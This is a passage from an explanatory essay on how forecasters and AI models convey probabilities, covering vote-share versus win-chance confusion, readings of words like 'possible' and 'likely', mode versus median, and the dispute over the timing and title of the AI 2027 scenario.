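chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50) / standard deviation),

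where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The standard deviation measures the typical size of the error, and about two-thirds of results should fall within one standard deviation of the forecast. For an expected share of 52% and a standard deviation of 3 points, z is 2/3, or 0.67, and Φ(0.67) is about 75%.

| Expected vote share | Standard deviation 1.5 points | 3 points | 4.5 points |
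|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 75% | 63% | 59% |
| 52% | 91% | 75% | 67% |
| 53% | 98% | 84% | 75% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 95% | 87% |

The table ignores the Electoral College, but it shows how forecasters who agreed about the polls in 2016 could disagree so much about Clinton's chances. The error in real polls is often about twice as large as their published margins suggest. A forecaster who overlooks this might assume an error of 1.5 points instead of 3 and give a 91% chance instead of 75%. Because such a figure is hard to check against results, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, warn that forecasters' incentives may influence how much uncertainty they state.

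A race can sound different when a candidate's vote share is converted into a chance of winning, even if the conversion is correct. A margin of error is usually two standard deviations, so a poll that gives a candidate 52% with a margin of error of 4 points has a standard deviation of about 2 points. A journalist might call that a statistical tie, but the candidate is about one standard deviation above 50%, which implies an 84% chance of winning.

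In 2024, the opposite confusion led people to accuse US election forecasters of dodging the question. On the Monday before the presidential election, The New York Times' polling average had Donald Trump and Kamala Harris within a point of each other in six swing states, and Nate Silver gave each a 50% chance of winning. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) responds to the accusation by comparing the forecasters to Las Vegas bookmakers, who offer even odds when they think two teams are equally likely to win. An even chance of winning also doesn't mean the result will be close. If a candidate's expected vote share is 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner gets more than 52% about half the time.

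### Reading 87% as a landslide

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (*Projecting Confidence*, 2020) tested how people convert between a candidate's vote share and chance of winning. In their first study, 4,151 members of a survey panel run by the Pew Research Center read about an invented Senate race between a candidate who shared most of their views and one who didn't. Some saw the like-minded candidate's expected vote share, some saw that candidate's chance of winning, and some saw both. Everyone then estimated both figures. The table gives the average answers when the like-minded candidate was furthest ahead.

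| What people saw | Their estimate of the vote share (forecast: 55%) | Their estimate of the chance of winning (forecast: 87%) |
|---|---|---|
| "55% of the vote" | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| "87% chance of winning" | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, overestimating the candidate's vote share by nearly ten points. Their estimates would make sense only if the vote share forecast had a standard deviation of about 13 points. Some people may have estimated the candidate's share assuming a win, but that would explain only about one point of the error, because that share is about 56% under the researchers' assumptions.

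Across the whole study, 38% of participants gave the same number for the vote share and the chance of winning. That figure overstates the confusion, because 17% answered 50% to both, which may have meant they thought the race was a toss-up. Better evidence of confusion is that 8.6% of those who saw only the chance of winning gave a vote share within a percentage point of it, compared with 0.6% of those who saw only the vote share.

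The hosts of FiveThirtyEight's politics podcast objected that people who saw the 87% probability were closer to the truth about who would win. They estimated a 70% chance, while those who saw the 55% vote share estimated 60%. Messing, in *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"*, concedes that a probability is slightly better at conveying who will win, but says that the paper's headline was about confusion, not accuracy. Both sides are right about the data. A vote share leads people to underestimate a strong favourite's chance of winning, and a probability leads them to overestimate the size of a modest lead. Participants may also have had good reason to doubt an 87% forecast so soon after 2016.

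The hosts also asked how 55% with a margin of error of 2 points could be equivalent to an 87% chance. Messing's calculation shows that the two aren't quite equivalent. The 2-point margin describes the average of 20 invented polls, but the 87% is based on the spread of single polls, which have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. If the uncertainty were only 2 points either way, the candidate would be almost certain to win. The mismatch probably didn't affect the results, because people gave the same answers whether or not they saw the margin of error.

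That last finding is a problem for statisticians' usual alternative to a chance of winning, which is to report the vote share with its margin of error. Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari recommended this after 2016. But readers who ignore the margin can't work out the chance of winning from the vote share.

### Whether forecasts keep voters at home

Westwood and colleagues also argue that probabilities discourage voting. In their second study, 1,171 people started with $15 each and played five rounds of a game. In each round, players belonged to a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's expected vote share and its chance of winning, both of which the researchers had set at random.

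Players voted less often as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect. Westwood and colleagues point out that Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, so effects of this size could matter in real elections.

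The game is a weak basis for that conclusion. Winning instead of losing was worth $4 and a vote cost $1, so voting paid off only if a player had more than a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. Players who abstained were usually saving money, and a lopsided forecast may have helped them see this. Everyone also saw both numbers, so we can't tell from the game how people behave when they see only a vote share. The estimated effect of each point away from even was similar for the two numbers (0.17 points of turnout for the chance of winning and 0.13 for the vote share). But vote shares stayed between 40% and 60%, which made their effect harder to detect.

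Other evidence on voting is mixed. In the Pew study, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities give people more extreme expectations than vote shares do, but they found no significant effect on intentions to vote among 854 people. Urminsky adds that the misreading is smallest in close races, where a drop in turnout could change the result. The researchers who ran the game reply that telling a survey you will vote is free, which is why they charged players for voting.

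There is better evidence that people vote less when they think a race is over. When voters in French overseas territories could learn the results of mainland exit polls before voting, turnout was 12 percentage points lower. In US surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. However, an exit poll is much more conclusive than a forecast, and people who don't plan to vote may pay less attention to how close a race is.

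Forecasts could change who wins only if they also kept more of one side's voters at home. There was no sign in the game that players on the leading team reacted differently from players on the trailing team, so the argument depends on who sees the forecasts. In 2016, the main sites publishing them had left-leaning audiences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of each candidate's supporters normally vote, but only 65% of those who follow a forecast do. If 20% of Clinton's supporters and 10% of Trump's followed the forecasts, Trump would win an otherwise tied race by about 0.36 points. That is more than his actual margin in Michigan but less than his margins in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Messing accepts that the data do not show conclusively that forecasts affected turnout in 2016, and the paper calls for experiments in real elections.

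### Formats that might help

Showing the vote share alongside the chance of winning prevents some confusion. In the Pew study, 2.1% of people who saw both repeated the chance of winning as the vote share, compared with 8.6% of those who saw only the chance of winning. But people who saw both were worse at estimating the chance of winning, because their estimates tended to drift towards the vote share.

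Another option is to say how often something happens and to whom. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. When the psychiatrist said instead that 3 to 5 of every 10 patients had such problems, patients seemed less anxious. For a 30% chance of rain, Gigerenzer and colleagues propose adding that the percentage doesn't describe how long, where or how much it will rain, and that it rains on 3 out of 10 occasions when meteorologists make this forecast. They didn't test the wording, and *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that earlier attempts to clarify rain forecasts had improved understanding slightly, if at all.

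Election forecasters don't have 10 similar elections to point to, but they can show simulated ones. In 2020 FiveThirtyEight put a set of maps at the top of its forecast, each showing one possible result, and made the chance of winning less prominent. An experiment by Alex Kale, Matthew Kay and Jessica Hullman suggests that this may achieve less than designers hope. They asked people to judge how likely an investment was to pay off, and showed some of them an animation of possible outcomes, one pair at a time. People could have estimated the probability by watching how often the investment did better, but many seemed to judge how far apart the averages were and turn that into a probability. A reader of election forecasts might similarly take a small lead to mean a nearly even chance of winning.

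Forecasters can also give separate probabilities for the different things people want to know. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a University of Washington forecasting website that gave the chance of more than 0.01 inches of precipitation in a 12-hour period, and the chances of more than 0.25 inches and more than 1 inch. Readers who wonder how heavily it might rain then don't have to guess from the chance of any rain at all.

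The wording may matter too. A literature review by the Met Office (2023), the UK's national weather service, notes that "30% probability" puts off some people who are comfortable with "30% chance" and interpret it correctly. It concludes that most people make better decisions when given probabilities, although some misunderstand them. It also advises forecasters to define the event clearly.

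## What readers take "probably", "likely" and "possible" to mean

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent said his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planning head was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

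In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls asking the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all approved the sentence, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. This was the twenty-ninth such estimate, and Kent began to wonder whether the board had spent five months agreeing on sentences that each member understood differently.

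Suppose that sending arms to Yugoslavia made sense if the chance of an attack was above 40%. The board member who meant 20% was then advising against sending them, while Kent, using the same words, was advising in favour. Nobody could score the estimate afterwards either, because "a serious possibility" could mean 20% or 80%. No attack came in 1951, so a 20% forecast would get a good Brier score of 0.04 and an 80% forecast a poor one of 0.64.

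Readers who see a word such as "probably" have to supply a number themselves, whereas a percentage gives them all the same number, though they may mistake what it is a percentage of.

### The numbers people give

Kent later proposed a table that tied words to fixed odds. More than a decade after the Yugoslav estimate, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, measured what officials already took the words to mean. He received answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For each of 41 expressions, they picked a probability from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, or said that no number applied. Wark counted people as agreeing on a meaning if at least 70% of them answered within 10 points of the most common answer.

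By that test, 16 of the 41 expressions had an agreed meaning, among them "probably", "likely" and "unlikely". "Serious possibility" did not, as the analysts' answers had two peaks and only 49% of analysts chose a figure from 50% to 70%. Policy officers generally gave lower numbers than analysts, such as 80% rather than 90% for "highly likely". But their most common answer for "serious possibility" was 70%, compared with 60% for analysts, so their tendency to give lower numbers does not fully explain the 1951 misunderstanding.

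*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mostly of students, medical workers and science writers. The averages for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, with "possible" as an exception. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and found that, for 29 of 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. The two findings are compatible because even a modest difference between large groups can be larger than chance would explain.

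The table puts Wark's results beside averages that *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled from published studies, including the review by Vogel and colleagues. Wark's analysts saw "almost certainly", "probably" and "possibly" instead of the adjectives.

| Expression | Average in published studies | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of that answer |
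|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 90% | 99% |
| Good chance | 72% | 70% | 81% |
| Probable | 68% | 75% | 90% |
| Believe | 67% | 70% | 55% |
| Likely | 66% | 70% | 83% |
| Better than even | 58% | 60% | 78% |
| Possible | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Serious possibility | no figure | 60% | 49% |

The averages are rough. For "reasonably possible", Vogel and colleagues report 62% and Duan and colleagues report 50%. People also tend to answer in round numbers. In a survey described in the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, 86% of the 2,091 answers ended in 0 or 5. The two-point gap between "probable" and "likely" is therefore too small to be informative.

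Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" to a probability word roughly halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale. Adding a negative such as "un-" gives a word about half as far from the opposite end. "Likely", at 66%, is 34 points short of 100, so by this rule "very likely" should be 17 points short of 100, at 83%, and "unlikely" should be 17 points above zero, at 17%. The averages compiled by Duan and colleagues are 85% for "very likely" and 20% for "unlikely".

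On average, readers place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely". The average reader takes "the bill is likely to pass" to mean a 66% chance that it passes, but takes "the bill is unlikely to fail" to mean a 20% chance of failure, and so an 80% chance that it passes. For a forecaster who wants to convey 30%, "unlikely" is too low and "possible" is too high. "Somewhat unlikely" comes close, with an average interpretation of 31%.

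Averages also hide how much individuals differ. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which people's figures for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. Writers vary at least as much as readers. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes an experiment in which 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe, in their own words, 11 probabilities shown on wheels of chance.

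People mostly agree on the order of these words. Vogel and colleagues report that British, Greek and Malaysian groups ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but attached considerably different numbers to them. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a review of medical research, did however find five terms that patients and health professionals interpret reliably. But even a reliable term covers a range of numbers, so someone whose decision depends on whether the chance is above 65% can't determine that from the word "likely".

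### Why "possible" is the least stable word

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) notes that some linguists explain probability words by thresholds. On this account, an event is "probable" if its chance is above some level. If the threshold is 90% for "almost certain" and 50% for "probable", the first covers a range of only 10 percentage points and the second covers 50. "Possible" applies to any chance above zero, so it covers almost the whole scale.

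Even a single person can take "possible" to cover a wide range of probabilities. Wallsten and Budescu report a study that asked people for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could mean. The typical person's range was more than 50 percentage points wide for "possible", compared with about 10 for "almost certain".

Listeners can narrow the range of "possible" by asking why the speaker didn't choose a stronger word. If the bill had a 70% chance, the forecaster would surely have said "probable", so "possible" must mean something lower. Kent recognised this as a common usage, in which "possible" ranks below "certain" and "probable" and means anything below 40%, 30% or 20%, depending on the speaker. He preferred the literal usage, in which "possible" means only that something is neither certain nor impossible. He wanted to reserve the word for events whose odds nobody could estimate,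 and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility", because readers have to guess how much the adjective raises the odds.

A reader who takes "possible" literally and has to name a single number may well choose 50%, the middle of the scale. Wark recorded a range as its midpoint, so Kent's range for "possible", 10% to 90%, would have become 50% in his results. An answer of 50% can therefore mean "an even chance" or "I can't tell".

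The average probability people give for "possible" may be one that hardly anyone has in mind. Mosteller and Youtz's average was about 37%, but the answers tended to cluster near zero and near 50%. If 70% of people said 50% and the other 30% said 5%, the average would be 36.5%, although nobody's answer was close to that. Ulmer and colleagues cite an average of 42% and a spread from 17% to 89%.

### How the event changes the word

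The probability people attach to a word can depend on how common the event is. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues in which people gave the same expressions higher probabilities when the event was frequent than when it was rare.

Readers are often right to consider how common an event is when they interpret a word such as "likely". Suppose a forecaster uses "likely" for anything from 50% to 95%, and 90% of government bills pass but only 5% of bills from individual members do. If the forecaster calls one bill of each kind "likely" to pass, they probably mean a figure near the top of the range for the government bill and near the bottom for the other. The reader goes wrong only if the forecaster uses a narrower range than the reader assumes. A forecaster who means 70% for both bills can prevent the mistake by writing 70%.

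Readers also take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the consequences are more severe. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found this in 1990, with base rates held equal. Fear may distort readers' judgement, or readers may assume that the speaker is being tactful. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert (2006) compared deafness with insomnia, presented as equally common, and found that "possible" suggested a higher chance of deafness. A doctor has more reason to soften bad news about deafness, so a patient may suspect that the chance is higher than "possible" suggests.

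Suppose a doctor who calls insomnia "possible" always means a 40% chance. When the same doctor calls deafness "possible", half the time the chance is 40%, and half the time it is 80% and the doctor is being kind. A patient who knows this should take "possible" to mean 40% for insomnia and (40% + 80%) / 2 = 60% for deafness. The estimate for deafness is right on average, but too high for every patient whose doctor was speaking plainly. Ulmer and colleagues add that people hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status, so a manager who hears that a project "might" be late also has to judge whether the speaker is being polite.

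The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that "some possibility" and "quite uncertain" suggest similar probabilities but lead people to give opposite advice. Saying there is "some possibility" that a treatment will help draws attention to the chance of success and sounds like a reason to try it, whereas saying it is "quite uncertain" that it will help draws attention to the chance of failure and sounds like a reason not to.

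If both phrases mean about 30%, the umbrella rule gives the same answer for each, since it depends only on the probability and how bad each outcome would be. Someone who changes their advice with the phrase is either ignoring the probability or treating the phrase as a hint about what the speaker would do. The hint might be accurate, because a doctor who favours the treatment will probably choose the hopeful wording. But a table of average readings doesn't show it, and two forecasters who agree on the number can still steer their readers to different choices.

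### Expecting other people to agree

People rarely notice these differences in interpretation because they "naively assume" that others interpret the words as they do, according to Ho, Budescu and colleagues in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. In 1988 Brun and Teigen asked doctors to give, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would contain 90% of other doctors' interpretations. On average the ranges contained less than 65% of them, so the doctors underestimated how much they disagreed.

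The doctors expected their colleagues to differ, since they gave a range rather than a single figure, but they underestimated by how much. A miscalibrated forecaster is overconfident in the same way when events given a 90% chance happen only 65% of the time. The members of Kent's board had even more reason to think they agreed, because they had argued over the text together.

The speaker usually chooses whether to give a probability in words or numbers, and the listener has to interpret it. According to Vogel and colleagues, Brun and Teigen also found that doctors preferred to give probabilities in words while patients preferred to receive numbers. A word seems clear enough to the speaker, who already has in mind a number or at least a feeling of how likely the event is.

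### AI systems as readers

People now ask AI systems for forecasts, and many of the answers are in words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested how 19 language models interpret 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". For each expression, they asked each model ten times for the probability that the expression describes, as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 50 defined as a coin flip. They used Mosteller and Youtz's averages as the human benchmark.

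On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did. They gave about the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", and somewhat higher numbers for the other words. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%.

The models disagree with people less than that gap suggests. If people split between a low reading and a reading near 50%, then the models have adopted one of the two human readings, and the average of 37% matches neither. The models are also only five points above the average of 46% that Duan and colleagues compiled. Petridis and colleagues found that several of the strongest models, including GPT-5.4, gave more varied answers for "possible" when asked for an explanation along with the number. They suggest that writing out the reasons may bring up more than one meaning of the word.

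The models also treat opposite words more symmetrically than people do. People's average figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' answers add up to about 96%. The difference between "likely to pass" and "unlikely to fail" therefore shrinks from 15 points to about 4.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model used words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that described it, and in a separate conversation asked what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, and four smaller models did worse than that.

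All of these questions were about words on their own. Catarina Belem and colleagues found in 2024 that when an expression accompanied a statement, language models gave it a higher number if they took the statement to be true than if they took it to be false. People do this too, as the base-rate experiment showed, but the effect was much larger in the models. A model that turns "unlikely" into a percentage when summarising an analyst's report may therefore mix its own view into the analyst's.

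### AI systems as writers

Duan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about models and people. They prompted models to include expressions of uncertainty in their answers to exam and quiz questions, and recorded which answers were right. They then fitted a score to each expression to predict as accurately as possible whether an answer was correct. For GPT-4o on science questions, the fitted scores were far from the human averages.

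| Expression | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Average human reading |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Petridis and colleagues asked models what a word means, while Duan and colleagues measured how often a model was right when it used the word. GPT-4o was in both studies. In the test that went from number to word and back, it was off by only about 7 points on average, so it translates between numbers and words reasonably well, but the words it chooses don't match its accuracy.

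A person may also define "very likely" as 85% and still be right only half the time when they say it. Duan and colleagues compare how often GPT-4o was right when it used these words with what people say the words mean, so part of the gap they report is ordinary miscalibration. To show that models use the words differently from people, they would also need to know how often people are right when they say "very likely".

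Every fitted score that Duan and colleagues list for GPT-4o is a whole multiple of 1/31, from 0 for "likely" to 1 for "absolutely certain", which suggests that they stretched the scores to fill the scale from 0 to 1. If so, the zero means that "likely" had the lowest score of any expression, not that every answer containing it was wrong. Some expressions may also have been too rare to score accurately, a problem they tried to reduce by pulling the scores of similar phrases together.

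Other evidence supports their main point that a model's choice of words is a poor guide to its accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues analysed answers from five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some cases the strength of the models' phrases matched their accuracy perfectly, but in others the models used stronger phrases for less accurate answers.

Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads a model's statement that side effects are "unlikely" will underestimate the probability the model meant, because models attach higher numbers to "unlikely" than people do. Their warning depends on the model starting from a probability and then picking the matching word. Models had to do that in the test with numbers, but they may not when they answer ordinary questions.

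Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tested whether the phrases three small open models use to express uncertainty match how consistently they answer. They asked a model the same question many times and counted how often its other answers were compatible with the one it gave. If a model names the same film director in half of its attempts, its consistency is 50%, and a suitable phrase would be "it is possible that". They then scored how closely the model's phrases matched its consistency. A perfect match scores 1, and a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5.

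Without special instructions, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53, because they seldom hedged. When the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, the scores rose only to 0.55–0.59. Eikema and colleagues then inserted phrases that matched the measured consistency into the models' own answers and trained the models on the result. The scores rose to 0.71–0.79.

The training didn't teach the models any facts. The largest of the three answered 24% of the questions correctly before it and 22% after. Its phrases now show how often it would give the same answer again, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will still write "certain". Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gives a number instead of a phrase. It scored 0.81, compared with 0.78 for the same model using phrases, and its readers don't have to guess what "possible" means.

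## Two meanings of "most likely"

A forecaster who says that a bill "will most likely pass" is claiming a high probability. "Most" works here much as "very" does, and in the studies that Duan and colleagues compiled, the average reader took "very likely" to mean 85%. But calling October "the most likely month" for the bill to pass means only that October is more probable than any other single month. In the earlier distribution for the bill, October was the most likely month with a probability of only 35%.

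"Most likely" can mean "more likely than any other outcome" or "very likely". With two possible outcomes, these meanings are close, because the favourite must have more than half the probability. When Nate Silver wrote that Clinton would "most likely" win, at about 72%, the phrase was right in the first sense and a little strong in the second. With more outcomes, the meanings can differ much more, because the favourite among n outcomes needs only a little more than 1/n. In a field of ten candidates, 11% can be enough to make someone the favourite.

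Some sentences allow both readings. "The bill is most likely to pass in October" can mean that it will very probably pass that month, or that October is the best single guess.

### One forecast, several "most likely" answers

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives these probabilities, invented for illustration, for the year when AI first beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

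| Year of arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 9% | 64% |
| 2031 | 7% | 71% |
| 2032 | 5% | 76% |
| Later or never | 24% | |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2027, though there is an 80% chance that AI does not reach this level that year. The median, or halfway point, is 2029.

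The mode also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. "Later or never" has a probability of 24%, more than any single year, so it is the mode if the forecaster counts it as one outcome.

| How someone divides the outcomes | Most likely outcome | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every year separately, including those after 2032, with "never" on its own | 2027 | 20% |
| Single years up to 2032, then "later or never" | Later or never | 24% |
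| By the end of 2027; 2028 to 2032; later or never | 2028 to 2032 | 48% |
| By the end of 2027; after that or never | After 2027 or never | 72% |

(The first row assumes that neither "never" nor any single later year reaches 20% on its own.) The forecaster's beliefs are the same in all four rows. The median stays in 2029 however you group the years, so it is harder to shift by accident or on purpose.

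Which figure to use depends on the task. Someone who wins a prize only for naming the exact year should say 2027 and expect to lose four times in five. Someone penalized for each year of error should say 2029, because the median gives the smallest average error. Someone deciding whether to be ready by the end of 2027 should use the 28% instead. By the umbrella rule, they should prepare if being caught unprepared is more than about 2.6 times as bad as preparing needlessly.

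### Weak rivals make a favourite feel stronger

In experiments from 1998, the psychologists Paul Windschitl and Gary Wells found that an outcome seems more likely when the remaining probability is split among several unlikely alternatives than when most of it belongs to one likely alternative, even if the outcome's own probability is the same. Someone with 30 of the 100 tickets in a raffle will tend to feel more hopeful if seven other people hold ten tickets each than if one person holds all 70. They suggested that this happens because people compare an outcome with its strongest alternative, when they should compare it with all the alternatives together.

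Readers can make the same mistake with a list of arrival years. If a forecast gives 20% for 2027, 15% for 2028 and 12% for 2029, then 2027 is the most likely of the three, but there is still an 80% chance that the arrival won't happen that year.

Scholars of language have asked whether an outcome can ever be "probable" just because it is more likely than each alternative. The philosopher Seth Yalcin has set out a simple account in which an event is probable if its chance is above 50%. The linguist Daniel Lassiter treats "likely" more like "tall", a word whose standard shifts with the context, so an outcome with a 40% chance might count as likely if every alternative had a much lower chance.

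Ordinary speech gives the simple account some support. The sentence "2027 is the most likely year, but it probably won't happen in 2027" makes sense. "It will probably happen in 2027, but it probably won't happen in 2027" is a contradiction, although it should be acceptable if a 20% chance could count as probable just by being higher than the chance for any other year. Someone on Lassiter's side can answer that the second half of the sentence introduces a new alternative, the 80% chance that it doesn't happen in 2027, and so raises the standard for "probably". Either way, a listener who hears only "likely" can't be sure which alternatives the speaker had in mind.

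### The most likely path is unlikely

A scenario is a forecast of many things at once, and each added detail can only lower its probability. Suppose that a scenario has ten steps, and that each step follows its favourite outcome with a 70% chance, given that all the earlier steps did too. The chance that the whole scenario comes true is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, or about 3%.

No other path is more likely than the one with no surprises. If the chances stay at 70% after a surprise, any particular path with one surprise has a probability of at most 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or about 1.2%. But there are so many paths with surprises that the forecaster should expect about three surprises. The chance of exactly three is 27%, about nine times the chance of none.

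A scenario that assumes the most likely outcome at each step can also finish too early. Suppose each of the ten steps takes three months if it goes as expected and nine months if something gets in the way. If every step goes as expected, they take 30 months in total, but the chance of that is the same 3%. With three surprises, which is both the most likely number and the median, they take 48 months. The scenario is too fast because surprises in this example can only cause delay. If a breakthrough might shorten some steps, the gap would be smaller or could reverse.

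A scenario can still be useful when it will almost certainly be wrong as a whole. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland describes a tradeoff between vague statements, which are more likely to be true, and a detailed story, which gives people specific hypotheses to examine. A critic can also grade the steps of the story one at a time. If seven of the ten happen, the forecaster who gave each 70% has done about as well as they expected, even though the whole story did not happen.

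### A scenario set in 2027

Lifland was discussing *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. In one ending the company races on, and in the other it slows down.

The introduction to AI 2027, published in April 2025, describes the scenario as its authors' "best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI and also as "one of many possible futures". Both descriptions are fair if "best guess" means the mode, the single most likely outcome. A reader who took it to mean "what will probably happen" would have misunderstood what the authors believed.

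Lifland said in the interview that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication his median had moved later, but nearly everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. One author has since put most of the team's modes at 2027 or 2028. The team had considered moving the story a year later but decided the rewriting would take too long and change little.

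The table shows the median years that Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when the team began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

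So by April 2025 no author's median matched the scenario's date. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that other members of the team, himself included, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast.

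The scenario's year, 2027, was a mode, but its pace within that year was close to a median. The authors wrote that AI's progress during 2027, from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks, was roughly their median guess, and that it could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. A reader who knew only that the scenario was "most likely" could not have known which parts were modes and which were medians.

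A critic on an Effective Altruism forum called it "a bit disingenuous" to set the story in the most likely year when the medians were later, and would have chosen 2029 or 2030. A co-author replied that a mode is a fine choice as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. In the invented forecast above, 2027 covers the 8th to the 28th percentile, so only the part of the year after the 15th percentile falls within that range.

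It is fair to ask how open the authors were. At publication, they explained the difference between mode and median in a footnote. More than seven months later, on 22 November 2025, they added a paragraph to the foreword saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

### An old mode against a new median

In December 2025 the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a new forecasting model, and newspapers soon reported that its forecasts had changed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

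In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the old modal year with a different kind of figure. It also objected that The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc had implied that the AI 2027 authors had been confident of 2027.

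The authors count a year given without a month as the middle of that year. Kokotajlo's new median of December 2030 is therefore about three and a half years after a mode of 2027, but about two and a half years after his old median of 2028. The reports were right that his forecast had moved later, but a year of the apparent delay came from comparing a mode with a median.

The distortion would be greater for Lifland. His median moved by three and a half years, from 2031 to January 2035, but January 2035 is seven and a half years after the scenario's 2027. The model's website showed results for Lifland's settings by default, and four of the news reports treated those results as Kokotajlo's view. A reader could therefore compare Kokotajlo's mode with Lifland's forecast and mistake the difference for a change of mind.

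Each default result was the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The authors warn that this date can differ significantly from the median of many simulations. In the ten-step example, each step takes three months in 70% of cases, so its median duration is three months. The ten medians add up to 30 months, but the median total is 48 months.

The team accepts some responsibility, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it had not prominently displayed its new mode or old medians. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default. In the comments under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a member of the team says they wrote to each publication's contact address. One replied and denied that its article contained a mistake.

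### The argument about the title

Much of the confusion came from the title, which contains a year but no probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky later wrote that the authors had pretended to be prophets, sacrificing credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains. Kokotajlo answered that the team had consulted Yudkowsky early in the project, before it had a title, and would probably have chosen another name if he had objected before publication. The team had surveyed its members on possible titles, and Kokotajlo thought in hindsight that only "What Superintelligence Looks Like", one of his favourites, would have been better.

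Others defended the title. One argued that if AI has plainly changed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will criticize the authors for choosing that year, and if it hasn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism. Another thought that no other title would have attracted as much attention. Lifland repeated that the scenario was never a confident prediction of AGI in 2027, and that the website had made this clear.

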